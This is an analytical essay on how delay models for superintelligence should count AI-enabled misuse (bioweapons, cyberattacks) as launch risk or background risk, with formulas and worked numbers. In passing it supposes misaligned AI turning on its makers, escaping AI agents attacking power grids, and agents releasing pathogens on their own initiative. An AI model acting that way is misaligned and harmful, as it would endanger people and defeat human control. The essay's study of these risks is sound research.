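# Counting AI-enabled misuse as AI risk or background risk when weighing a delay of advanced AI

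## What does a delay model weigh, and why is AI-enabled misuse hard to place in it?

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but it could also protect people from other catastrophes. Building the most powerful systems later gives developers more time to make them safe, but it leaves everyone exposed for longer to pandemics, wars and other dangers those systems might have prevented. A delay model is a calculation that weighs the danger from AI against the danger from waiting to find when, or whether, to build. The system is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, and "launch" means the moment its makers put it into use.

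The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed slowing AI development by capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for instance at 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled whether a regulator could keep risk under such a cap while also limiting how late each advance arrives.

AI can help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks years before any AI can protect the world from the results. It isn't obvious whether a delay model should count this as a danger of building AI or as one of the dangers people face while they wait. Building the simplest delay model from its parts helps show why.

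### Hazard rates, and two kinds of risk

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a given catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet. Homeowners on floodplains live with one. The US Geological Survey, in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, takes a house with a 1% chance of flooding in any year and works out its chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which is 26%. (It falls short of 30% because some of those years would bring a second or third flood to a house that had already flooded.)

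The general rule uses the exponential function. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through t years unharmed is

survival = exp(−ht)

For the house, h is 0.01 and t is 30, so survival is exp(−0.3), or about 74%. When the rate changes over time, one adds up the hazards and then converts the total to a probability. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 11%.

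The floodplain is a case of state risk, which builds up for as long as someone stays in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as having surgery. The patient runs the risk of dying on the table once, and postponing the operation from March to June doesn't add three months of that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the distinction, calls transition risk "step risk". EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that the two call for different attitudes to time. An asteroid strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, so there is always some reason to end a state risk sooner. There is no such presumption for a transition risk, and whether to postpone surgery depends on whether the surgeon is getting better.

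Real decisions often involve both ongoing and one-time risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who faces a small risk of death each day from the disease and a large one-time risk from the operation.

### Binder's model

In 2021 Binder published what is probably the smallest model that includes both AI risk and background risk. Its assumptions are severe. Humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, meaning it does what its makers intend, humanity reaches a "win-state" and faces no further danger. If it is misaligned, everyone dies. The only goal is to maximize the chance of reaching the win-state.

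Suppose the launch takes place in year t. Humanity first has to last that long, and its chance of doing so is exp(−ht), where h is the yearly rate of extinction from everything else. It then has to survive the launch. Call the risk at launch q. Multiplying the two gives

chance of a good outcome = exp(−ht) × (1 − q)

Waiting makes sense because safety research lowers q in the meantime. If q never changed, waiting would be pointless, since the first factor only shrinks. In Binder's worked case, q falls by a constant proportion L each year. If L is 10%, a launch risk of 20% falls to roughly 18% after a year.

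Now compare launching today with launching slightly later. The wait removes launch risk at the rate Lq. It costs h(1 − q), because an extinction during the wait destroys only those futures in which the launch would have gone well. So waiting pays as long as Lq is greater than h(1 − q), and rearranging that gives the launch threshold:

launch when q has fallen to h / (L + h)

Binder sets the background extinction rate at 0.1% a year and L at 10%. The threshold is then 0.001 divided by 0.101, or about 1%. It is this low because the background rate is small relative to L. At a launch risk of 20%, another year of research removes about 2 percentage points of launch risk and adds less than 0.1 points of background risk. At a launch risk of 0.5%, the same year removes only 0.05 points and adds about 0.1, so the wait has gone on too long. Starting from 20%, the best wait is about 30 years, which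 raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 96%.

A higher starting level of danger, q, makes the wait longer but does not change the risk threshold at which it should end, which depends only on how h compares with L. That threshold is very sensitive to h. Binder notes that a government which counts only its own survival will use a higher background rate than humanity as a whole should. If it puts that rate at 1% a year, ten times Binder's figure, its threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. Adding a danger to h therefore raises the level of risk at which launching is justified under the model.

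Neither number is a measurement. The 10% rate of safety progress and the smooth decline in q are assumptions chosen to give a feel for the result. Under Binder's more general condition, which doesn't assume a smooth decline, one should wait as long as the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background rate. That condition is hard to dispute if one accepts the setup, but people can still disagree about which dangers belong in h.

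### Two boxes

Binder's model can count a danger only as part of q, the launch risk, or h, the background risk for each year of waiting. The standard examples are easy to classify, with asteroids in h and a superintelligence that turns on its makers in q.

The asteroid and the misaligned superintelligence are easy to classify because several properties happen to coincide. The asteroid has nothing to do with AI, its danger accumulates year by year, and the pace of AI research doesn't change its likelihood. AI causes the danger from a misaligned superintelligence, which begins at launch, and a later launch gives researchers more time to reduce it. So "caused by AI", "happens at launch" and "falls with delay" all sort the two risks the same way, and an analyst can use any of these tests without noticing which one the classification depends on.

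This loose sorting did little harm while estimates of background risk were low. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the 2014 book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI itself. On that view, waiting adds little risk, so it hardly matters exactly which risks h includes. It matters much more if AI is making each year before launch more dangerous.

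### What counts as AI-enabled misuse

AI-enabled misuse is deliberate harm by people whom AI has made more capable, such as the release of a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. It differs from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, makes much the same distinction. It puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Its definition of loss of control adds that there is no clear path to regaining control.

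The line between misuse and loss of control is sometimes blurry. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less of it. That would start as misuse and end as loss of control. But the distinction works well enough for most of the cases that worry biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, in which the AI does what its user tells it and the danger comes from the user.

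Uplift is how much AI raises a person's or group's ability to do something, compared with having no AI. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and another only ordinary resources such as the internet, then comparing how the two perform. Uplift is easy to confuse with marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extra risk from releasing a particular model on top of what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose two equally capable models come out a month apart. The second may give a novice as much uplift as the first did and still add almost nothing to the danger, because the novice could have used the first. Delaying the second model would therefore do little to reduce the danger that already exists.

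To convert uplift into a hazard rate, an analyst also needs to know how many people would attempt misuse, what they lack besides knowledge, and how bad a success would be. For biological misuse, Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult to say how far material barriers still hold people back.

The last term is intermediate AI, which means AI that can give dangerous help but cannot yet protect the world from the results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Protective capability is AI or AI-built technology that would sharply cut such risks. Binder's model assumes it will arrive complete at launch, and intermediate AI fills the years before then.

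### Why it fits neither box

AI-enabled misuse doesn't fit well in the launch risk, q, even though AI causes it. People run that risk when they launch a superintelligence, and they can avoid it by not launching. They cannot avoid the misuse of intermediate AI that way. A world that builds models good enough to help with a bioweapon, and then decides never to go further, still has those models. People will also have faced this danger for years before anyone launches a superintelligence.

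So perhaps AI-enabled misuse belongs in h, since it accumulates like a state risk: each year that capable models are available gives ill-intentioned people more opportunities to misuse them. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), abandons the assumption that AI produces only transition risk. In Gan's model, AI produces both kinds. State risk builds up with each month a model is in service, because people might misuse it or the model might do something its developers did not want. Step risk comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

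That describes misuse better than Binder's two categories can. Oddly, though, Gan mentions misuse as a source of monthly risk but gives it no outcome of its own in the model. The only catastrophe the model includes is an irreversible loss of human control, which the paper treats as misalignment. If someone used an obedient AI to start a pandemic, that would be a clear case of misuse, but the pandemic would not count as a catastrophe in the model unless humans also lost control of AI.

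Counting misuse as background risk has a further, more fundamental problem. In Binder's model, a delay exposes people to more years of background risk but does not change its rate, h. That is right for asteroids, but it may be badly wrong for misuse, because the extra danger comes from AI and the delay is a policy about AI.

In a made-up timeline, intermediate AI arrives in year 2 and a protective superintelligence in year 7. For the five years between, people are exposed to AI-enabled misuse without the superintelligence's protection. If a government delays only the superintelligence by three years, this gap grows to eight years. If it slows the whole field so that both arrive three years late, the gap is still five years but starts later. If it stops development before year 2, the gap does not open and people face only the older dangers for as long as the halt lasts. All three policies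 are delays, but Binder's model cannot distinguish between them because it contains only one date. The misuse rate within the gap could also rise as models improve and spread, or fall if defenders use the extra time well.

Binder assumes that launching an aligned superintelligence ends all danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer and in lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. If Nielsen is right, a launch can go exactly as its makers intended and still leave many people with access to terrible weapons. Some misuse would then belong in q, which would have to cover more than the chance of misalignment. This post-launch misuse is separate from the misuse of intermediate AI. If a model combines the two, delay will appear to reduce risks that people actually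 face while they wait.

### Which disasters count

A misuse estimate also has to cover the same outcome as the delay model it is used in. Binder's h covers only extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a slightly wider category, existential catastrophe, which covers anything that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would fall outside both definitions.

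This matters because most of the misuse people worry about would fall well short of extinction. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack with a million deaths at 1% a year. Adding that to Binder's 0.1% would raise the launch threshold from about 1% to about 10%, but the result would be nonsense because it would treat a million deaths as equivalent to everyone dying. The expert's figure might be consistent with almost no extinction hazard. Smaller disasters could still raise existential risk indirectly, for example by starting a war or wrecking the institutions that oversee AI, but someone has to estimate that link separately.

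A model with a different goal can count such attacks directly. Bostrom measures outcomes by the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, so a million deaths count in proportion to the years of life lost. Either choice is reasonable as long as the launch risk and the waiting risk refer to the same kind of loss.

An analyst who wants to include AI-enabled misuse in a delay model therefore has to answer three questions. The first is whether to count it as part of the risk of launching, as part of the risk of waiting, or separately. The second is how large it is, as a yearly hazard of the kind of catastrophe the model covers. The third is whether the particular delay being considered would reduce that hazard, leave it unchanged, or allow more years for such a catastrophe to happen.

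## Where have analysts put AI-enabled misuse, and by what rule?

Most analysts who categorize catastrophic risks weren't modeling a delay, and hardly any explain why they put an AI-assisted attack in one category rather than another. Some sort by type of threat and count an AI-assisted pandemic as a pandemic risk. Others sort by cause and count it as an AI risk. Writers who model launch dates tend to sort by timing and treat everything that happens before launch as background risk. An analyst could also sort by decision and count against a delay only the danger that the delay adds.

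Whether AI-enabled misuse counts as AI risk affects the risk estimates people quote. In *Stages of Survival*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an underappreciated reason people disagree about the probability of doom is that they classify scenarios differently, including what they count as the source of a catastrophe. Two forecasters could agree on how likely every possible disaster is and still report very different figures for "AI risk".

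### By type of threat

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord reviewed how four of the dangers in his book on existential risk (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI) had changed in about five years. He discusses language models and bioterrorism under pandemics, in a passage headed "AI in Biotech". His passage on AI covers the shift from game-playing agents to language models, the race between companies, and the new interest from governments, but doesn't mention bioweapons.

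Ord describes two ways AI could lead to a pandemic. The first is by speeding up science in general. When he wrote his book, biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind has since used AlphaFold to publish structures for 200 million. Ord sees no direct existential risk in that example, but he thinks rapid progress in biology could create new dangers faster than people can anticipate them. The second way is through language models that make it easier for ill-intentioned people to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen.

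He regards help from language models as speeding up an existing trend, not as a new kind of danger. Biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler labs. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, so a lot depends on how many people could, and AI is one of several things increasing that number. With invented numbers, if one capable person in a million would try, a pool of 10,000 capable people has about a 1% chance of containing someone who would, and a pool of 100,000 has about a 10% chance.

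Sorting risks by type is sensible for someone planning defences. Ord's pandemic category already includes both lab escapes and terrorism, and the defences he is most excited about work against natural and engineered pathogens alike. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample, can detect an unfamiliar virus of either kind, and cleaner indoor air slows its spread. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on ventilation needs to know the total risk of a pandemic, and would gain little from knowing what share of that risk involved AI. Sorting by type also means the analyst doesn't have to guess whether a particular terrorist would have succeeded without AI.

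A delay model that uses the pandemic figure from a survey like this as h, its background rate, would treat AI's contribution to that figure as fixed. But Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities from future systems. A pandemic figure from before capable language models may instead leave out AI's contribution entirely, and readers can't tell this from the label "pandemics".

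None of this is a mistake on Ord's part, since he was surveying risks, not choosing a launch date. But his list shows how hard it is to sort risks consistently by type. His entry "Unaligned AI" describes a cause, while "Pandemics" describes an outcome, so a pathogen released by an AI agent on its own initiative would fit under both.

### By cause

People who write mainly about AI more often sort risks by cause, which makes AI-enabled misuse an AI risk. A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside has malicious use as one of its categories, and the practice has continued. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several such overviews. One divides frontier risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and another has a heading for malicious use. A third has no heading for misuse and divides the subject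 into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance.

The economist Charles Jones classifies risks by cause, using a model that separates AI risk from all other risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he names "bad actors" as one form of AI risk. His example is a data centre full of Nobel-calibre AI biochemists, which could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. He calls the other form, an alien superintelligence that people may be unable to control, more speculative.

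Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The danger in his model is a one-time extinction risk at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the base case. It depends on spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%. Spending per person is x, N is the number of people, and α describes how well the spending works. The largest share of the risk that spending could remove is φ. Jones sets it at one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%.

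The recommended budgets are large because governments value lives highly. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's base case, the best level of spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP.

The discount factor, which scales down the value of future life, can include other existential risks, such as asteroids. The more likely people are to die from something else, the less the future is worth today, and the less they should spend to protect it from AI.

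Jones's best budget depends heavily on whether danger from bad actors counts as AI risk or background risk. Suppose half of Jones's 1% AI risk comes from bad actors. Counting that half a percentage point as AI risk is a reason to spend more. If it counted as background risk instead, alongside asteroids, the remaining AI risk would be 0.5% and the best budget would fall by nearly half, to 8.3% of GDP. The higher background risk would also mean heavier discounting, which would lower the budget very slightly further.

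For Jones's question, sorting by cause is the right choice. A safety budget can pay for guarding models against misuse as well as for alignment research, so the person setting it should count both risks. Sorting by cause also makes it harder for AI and biosecurity specialists to leave the problem to each other. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, makes a similar case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The essay estimates that if AGI arrives by 2070, there is about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, and about another 6% from everything else connected with AGI, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war made worse by AI. It urges Open Philanthropy to pay more attention to the risks other than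 loss of control, partly because the funder already worked on both AI and biosecurity.

The essay starts from forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if this happened. Multiplying these and dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The essay then works through sixteen scenarios, which differ in how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates, and whether AI is aligned. It assigns 35% of the catastrophes to loss of control and 65% to everything else. It treats about 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes as unrecoverable, against about 35% of the others, so the two groups contribute about equally to existential risk.

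The essay admits that many of these inputs are guesses. The starting figure is also ambiguous, because forecasters may have differed on whether to count misuse. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that discusses similar questions, quotes Metaculus's definition of an AI-caused catastrophe as one that results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". If a terrorist got useful advice from a chatbot, spent a year in a lab and released a virus, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the disaster met that definition. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%, and disagreement about classification may well be one reason for the wide spread, though it can't be the only one. If most forecasters were thinking of AI takeover, the essay should have added misuse to their figure rather than treating misuse as part of it.

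The word "principally" points to a general difficulty with sorting by cause. An attack needs somebody with a motive, materials and practical skill, and AI may supply only part of the skill. An analyst then has to either pick a threshold above which the attack counts as AI risk or divide the risk between the two categories. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* makes this kind of choice about a nuclear war that a misaligned AGI helps bring about by damaging public understanding. It counts the war as loss of control.

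In a delay model, sorting risks by cause also makes waiting look safer than it is. Postponing the next AI system does not reduce misuse of existing ones, but an analyst who put all AI-caused danger into q would be assuming that this misuse shrinks with every year of alignment research.

### By timing

Someone deciding when to launch a superintelligence needs to know the chance that people survive until then, and for that purpose it doesn't matter what might kill them. So h should cover everything that could cause extinction before the launch, including AI.

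Binder appears to include some AI risk in the background risk from the start. The post lists bioweapons, nuclear weapons and other, malicious AI systems as threats that a superintelligence could defend people against. Binder doesn't say how much of the 0.1% a year background risk comes from AI.

Bostrom works out the timing approach in more detail, dividing the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. For most of the paper, he assumes people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year before launch, which gives them 40 more years on average. In the section "Shifting mortality rates", he considers what happens if the rate changes around when AGI becomes possible.

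Near-AGI systems could raise the death rate by spreading the ability to make new and deadlier bioweapons or by enabling vast swarms of autonomous drones. They might also destabilise politics and people's grasp of what is true, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. Medical breakthroughs from such systems might instead lower the death rate, but Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach a large part of the world. Most people who die now die of ageing and other medical problems, so beneficial uses of AI outside medicine wouldn't have much immediate effect on the average death rate.

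He concludes that if mortality changed dramatically around that time, it would more likely rise than fall. This gives him another reason to keep the wait short once AGI exists, or once a slightly weaker system has dangerous uses. Good medical news would favor a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because most of them could expect to live that long.

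To model the bad case, Bostrom doubles the death rate to 1 in 20 a year at the start of Phase 2. The appendix counts years of life using the old death rate during Phase 1 and the new rate during the pause, while launch risk falls on the same schedule as before. The higher death rate shortens the best pause. Bostrom calls the effect "fairly modest" at this setting and says it would be stronger if the danger rose further.

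The effect is modest largely because Bostrom assumes that, once researchers have the finished system to study, safety research reduces launch risk very rapidly for weeks or months, fairly rapidly for about another year, and slowly after that. Waiting during the first months reduces the risk so much that it can be worthwhile even at double the death rate, but after a few years it reduces the risk so little that many pauses would have ended even without the doubling. Bostrom gives much the same explanation for why the best pause grows less than one might expect when mortality falls sharply.

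In Bostrom's doubled-mortality case, an extra 2.5% of everyone alive dies each year, or roughly 200 million people. That is more than three times the 62 million or so who die now from all causes, at his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. For AI-enabled misuse to add that many expected deaths, there would have to be something like a 10% chance every year of an attack that killed a quarter of humanity, which would be an extraordinarily high estimate. If the true hazard is much lower, misuse would shorten Bostrom's best pause by less than this case suggests.

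A detail in the appendix, however, may mean that the calculation understates the harm of a dangerous pause. Bostrom writes that the contribution from life after launch stays the same as in the earlier version of the model, where the number of survivors depends on the original death rate. Taken literally, this means that the extra people who die during the pause would lose their remaining years before launch but still enjoy the centuries afterwards. Bostrom may just have worded this loosely.

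In the section on mortality, Bostrom sorts risks by timing, regardless of who does the killing. Terrorists with new pathogens and governments at war raise the same death rate in his calculation because both act before launch. Oddly, he sorts by cause in the paper's introduction, where he expects background existential risk to grow because of powerful technologies other than AI and assigns the risks from AI to the path on which people build superintelligence.

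Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But one could agree with Häggström about that and still accept how Bostrom accounts for misuse during a late pause. By Phase 2 the dangerous near-AGI systems are already in use, and keeping a finished AGI in the lab for another six months doesn't recall them. Bostrom similarly notes that a pause could backfire by prolonging the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

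That warning is about existing AI, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown in Phase 1. If the death rate jumps when near-AGI systems arrive, delaying them by three years also delays the jump by three years. Bostrom's mortality tables don't cover this because the length of Phase 1 is fixed in them. His calculations in favour of hurrying through Phase 1 come from an earlier version of the model, in which mortality stays constant until launch. If mortality jumps, hurrying would also bring the jump forward.

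Sorting by timing is also awkward because it needs a launch date, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may come through a continuous series of advances and deployments with no specific moment of launch. A model released halfway through the series would then belong partly to the launch and partly to the background.

Classifying risks by timing also produces a strange result for misaligned AI. Suppose a reckless company's AI agent might escape and attack power grids two years before a careful company plans to launch its superintelligence. The attack would count as a background risk, and so as a reason to launch sooner. The careful company might reasonably see it that way because it can't control its rival, but a government with authority over both companies shouldn't, since it could slow the reckless one down.

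### By decision

A rule based on type, cause or timing classifies a danger before anyone has said what the delay would stop. An analyst can instead work out what would happen with and without the delay, and count only the difference. Binder, Bostrom and Jones don't state this as a rule for misuse, but it follows from Binder's formula if the hazard can differ between policies.

Let H be the total hazard people live through before launch, added up over all the years. The chance of a good outcome is then exp(−H) × (1 − q). Comparing an earlier launch with a later one, waiting is better when

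(1 − q later) / (1 − q earlier) > exp(H later − H earlier)

The right-hand side contains only the difference between the two totals. If a danger adds the same amount to H whether or not people wait, it cancels out, however frightening it is and whoever causes it.

In the invented timeline used earlier, intermediate AI arrives in year 2 and a protective superintelligence in year 7. If older dangers run at 0.1% a year throughout, and misuse adds 0.2% a year from the arrival of intermediate AI until the superintelligence launches, then with no delay people face seven years of the older dangers and five years of misuse, a total hazard of 1.7%.

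If a government delays only the superintelligence by three years, people face ten years of the older dangers and eight of misuse. The total risk rises to 2.6%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If the government slows the whole field by three years, intermediate AI arrives in year 5 and the superintelligence in year 10. People again face ten years of the older dangers but still only five of misuse, so the total is 2.0%. This is an increase of 0.3 points, all from the older dangers. An analyst who sorted risks by timing and added 0.3 points for every year of waiting would get the right increase in risk for delaying only the superintelligence, but three times the actual increase for slowing the whole field.

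The avoidable share, meaning the fraction of the misuse hazard that a particular slowdown would remove, captures this difference. If the older dangers run at b a year and misuse at m, each year of delay adds

b + (1 − a)m

where a is the avoidable share of the misuse that the extra years would otherwise bring. It is zero when the government delays only the superintelligence and one when it slows the whole field. Most real policies would fall somewhere between.

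The closest parallel in a published model is Jones's φ, the share of AI risk that spending can remove. The risk that spending can't remove doesn't affect his recommended budget, so doubling the total risk while halving φ would leave the budget unchanged. The parallel with delay is imperfect. Jones's model gives no reason to spend money on a danger that money can't reduce, but a danger that a delay can't reduce counts against delaying, because people have to live with it for longer.

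An analyst who sorts by decision also has to ask whether the launch would end the danger. In the example above it does, because the superintelligence is protective. If Nielsen is right that even a successful launch could leave dangerous technologies within many people's reach, some of the misuse during an extra year of waiting would have happened even without the delay, and the analyst shouldn't count it as a risk of the delay.

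The drawback is that nobody can look up the avoidable share, a, whereas an estimate of pandemic risk is a single figure that readers can compare with other people's. The avoidable share depends on which companies and countries a slowdown covers, whether it stops developers from publishing open-weight models, and how quickly weaker developers catch up in the meantime. Because it is a forecast about a policy, people who already like or dislike the policy will be tempted to choose a convenient value. If a is zero, all pre-launch misuse counts against delay, and if a is one, none of it does. Still, evidence can help to settle a disagreement about what a slowdown would do, while a disagreement about whether an AI-assisted pandemic is "really" an AI risk may never end.

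Sorting misuse by decision also doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Misuse of a model that is already public counts against delay, because people would face it for longer before protection arrived, but the company that published the model is still just as responsible.

### Five cases

The four approaches don't differ on how to classify asteroids or a superintelligence that turns on people at launch, but they do differ on most cases in between. Two of the cases in the table need explanation. Specialised biology software, such as a program that predicts protein structures, is AI by most definitions, but a slowdown aimed at large general-purpose models might not affect it. When AI speeds up science, the person who eventually misuses a discovery may never have used an AI system. Teaching chatbots to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't stop that person, but slowing the research might.

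In the last column, "against delay" means waiting adds to the danger, and "neutral" means waiting postpones the danger along with the launch. The entries are based on the assumption that a successful launch brings protection.

| Case | By type of threat | By cause | By timing | By decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of models already released | Background, as a pandemic or cyber risk | AI risk | Background | Against delay, because people are exposed for longer |
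| Misuse of future models | Background, as a pandemic or cyber risk | AI risk | Background, if it happens before launch | Neutral if the slowdown postpones the models too; against delay if other developers release equivalents on the old schedule |
| Misuse of specialised biology software | Background, as a pandemic risk | AI risk, if the analyst counts the software as AI | Background, if it happens before launch | Against delay if the slowdown covers only general-purpose models; neutral if it postpones the software as well |
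| Misuse of science sped up by AI | Background, under whichever threat the science enables | Unclear, because AI only brought the discovery forward | Background, if it happens before launch | Against delay for discoveries already made; neutral for those the slowdown postpones |
| An AI agent that attacks on its own | AI risk, or a pandemic if it uses a pathogen | AI risk | Background before launch; launch risk if the newly launched system is the attacker | Against delay if such agents are already in use; neutral if the slowdown postpones them, and in favour of delay if researchers use the time to make them safer |

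## How much does the placement change the recommended delay?

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rule of thumb that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of all other risks, and tends to raise it if AI risk is relatively low. This makes the placement of misuse look very important, because moving a danger from one side to the other changes both totals. Suppose misaligned AI contributes 7 points of risk, dangers unrelated to AI contribute 6, and AI-enabled misuse contributes 3. If misuse counts as AI risk, AI risk is 10 points and other risks are 6, so delay looks good. If misuse counts among the other risks, AI risk is 7 points and other risks are 9, so delay looks bad, even though the total is 16 points in both cases.

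McAleese gives synthetic biology as an example of a non-AI risk that delay could increase, but an AI-assisted pandemic could reasonably count as either AI risk or background risk. To work out how long to wait, we need yearly rates of risk rather than totals. Once those rates are in a formula, we can see how many years this choice adds to or subtracts from the recommended delay.

### Adding the avoidable share

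In the simplest delay model, the time to launch is when the launch risk q has fallen to h / (L + h), where L is the yearly rate of safety progress and h is the background hazard. With an avoidable share of a, each year of delay adds b + (1 − a)m, where b is the yearly hazard from older dangers and m the yearly hazard from misuse. Using that sum as h gives the rule

launch when q has fallen to [b + (1 − a)m] / [L + b + (1 − a)m]

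When a is 0, delay removes none of the misuse, and the formula gives the same answer as counting all of it as background risk. When a is 1, misuse drops out of h, as it would if an analyst simply counted all of it as AI risk.

This extension and its inputs are only illustrative. Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence today with a 20% risk of disaster, and safety research reduces that risk by 10% a year. Other extinction risks total 0.1% a year, and misuse has a 0.4% chance of killing everyone each year. The misuse figure is deliberately high, at four times those other risks combined.

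If delay removes none of the misuse, h is 0.5% a year. The threshold is then 0.005 / 0.105, or 4.8%, and the launch risk takes 14.4 years to fall that far. If delay removes half of the misuse, the threshold is 2.9% and the wait is 19.3 years. If delay removes all of it, the threshold is 1.0% and the wait is 30.1 years. The best delay roughly doubles from the first case to the last, even though the estimated dangers of misuse and superintelligence stay the same.

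The recommended wait grows faster as the avoidable share, a, approaches 1. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 adds about five years, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds almost eleven, because the wait depends on the ratio between hazards, and h falls by two fifths in the first step but by two thirds in the second. A slowdown that removed 90% of the misuse would justify a wait of 26.7 years, compared with 30.1 years if it removed all of it.

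The placement can also determine whether to wait at all. If the launch risk today were 4% instead of 20%, someone who counted all misuse as background would launch immediately, because 4% is below the 4.8% threshold, while someone who thought delay would remove all the misuse would wait 14 years.

Counting misuse as part of the launch risk gives a longer delay than any value of a does. An analyst who added 5 points to q for misuse, making it 25%, and left h at 0.1% would recommend a delay of 32.3 years. That calculation assumes that alignment research reduces the danger from terrorists by 10% a year, which is hard to believe when the models they use already follow instructions.

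### What a mistake costs

Choosing the wrong placement does less harm than a 16-year difference in the recommended delay might suggest, because the chance of a good outcome changes slowly around the best launch date. The table shows that chance for each of the three launch dates, depending on how much misuse the delay removes.

| Launch after | Delay removes none of the misuse | Delay removes half | Delay removes all |
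|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 years | 88.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| 19.3 years | 88.2% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| 30.1 years | 85.2% | 90.5% | 96.1% |

(These percentages leave out any misuse that people would face even with no delay, since it doesn't affect which date is best.)

Suppose a government waits 30.1 years because it believes a slowdown will prevent all the misuse, but the slowdown prevents none. The chance of a good outcome is 85.2%, when it could have been 88.6%. If the government makes the opposite mistake and launches after 14.4 years, the chance is 93.9%, when it could have been 96.1%.

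Waiting 15.7 years too long is the worse mistake here. It reduces launch risk by less than 4 points but, at 0.5% a year, adds nearly 8 points of background hazard. Launching 15.7 years too early adds roughly the same 4 points of launch risk and avoids about 1.6 points of background hazard.

A loss of 3 points in the chance of human survival means 240 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive, before counting anyone not yet born. That loss is still modest next to the effect of the launch risk itself. Launching today would give only an 80% chance of a good outcome, so even the worst entry in the table is 5 points better than not waiting.

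The middle row is probably the most useful for someone who doesn't know the avoidable share, because a launch after 19.3 years is less than 1 point worse than the best date in every column. An analyst who is unsure whether to call misuse "AI risk" or "background" would do better to put an intermediate value of a into the formula than to choose one label and use the extreme value it implies.

An analyst who calls misuse an AI risk and one who calls it a background risk will recommend the same date if both count (1 − a)m a year against the delay. The label causes errors when an analyst uses it to set a, instead of basing a on what the delay changes.

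### When the placement matters less

The difference between the longest and shortest waits is approximately

ln(1 + m/b) / L

where ln is the natural logarithm. It depends on how large misuse is compared with the other dangers, and on how fast safety research proceeds. The starting launch risk makes no difference, provided it is high enough that waiting is worthwhile in both cases. With launch risk at 50% today, for example, the two waits are 23.5 and 39.2 years, which are again 15.7 years apart.

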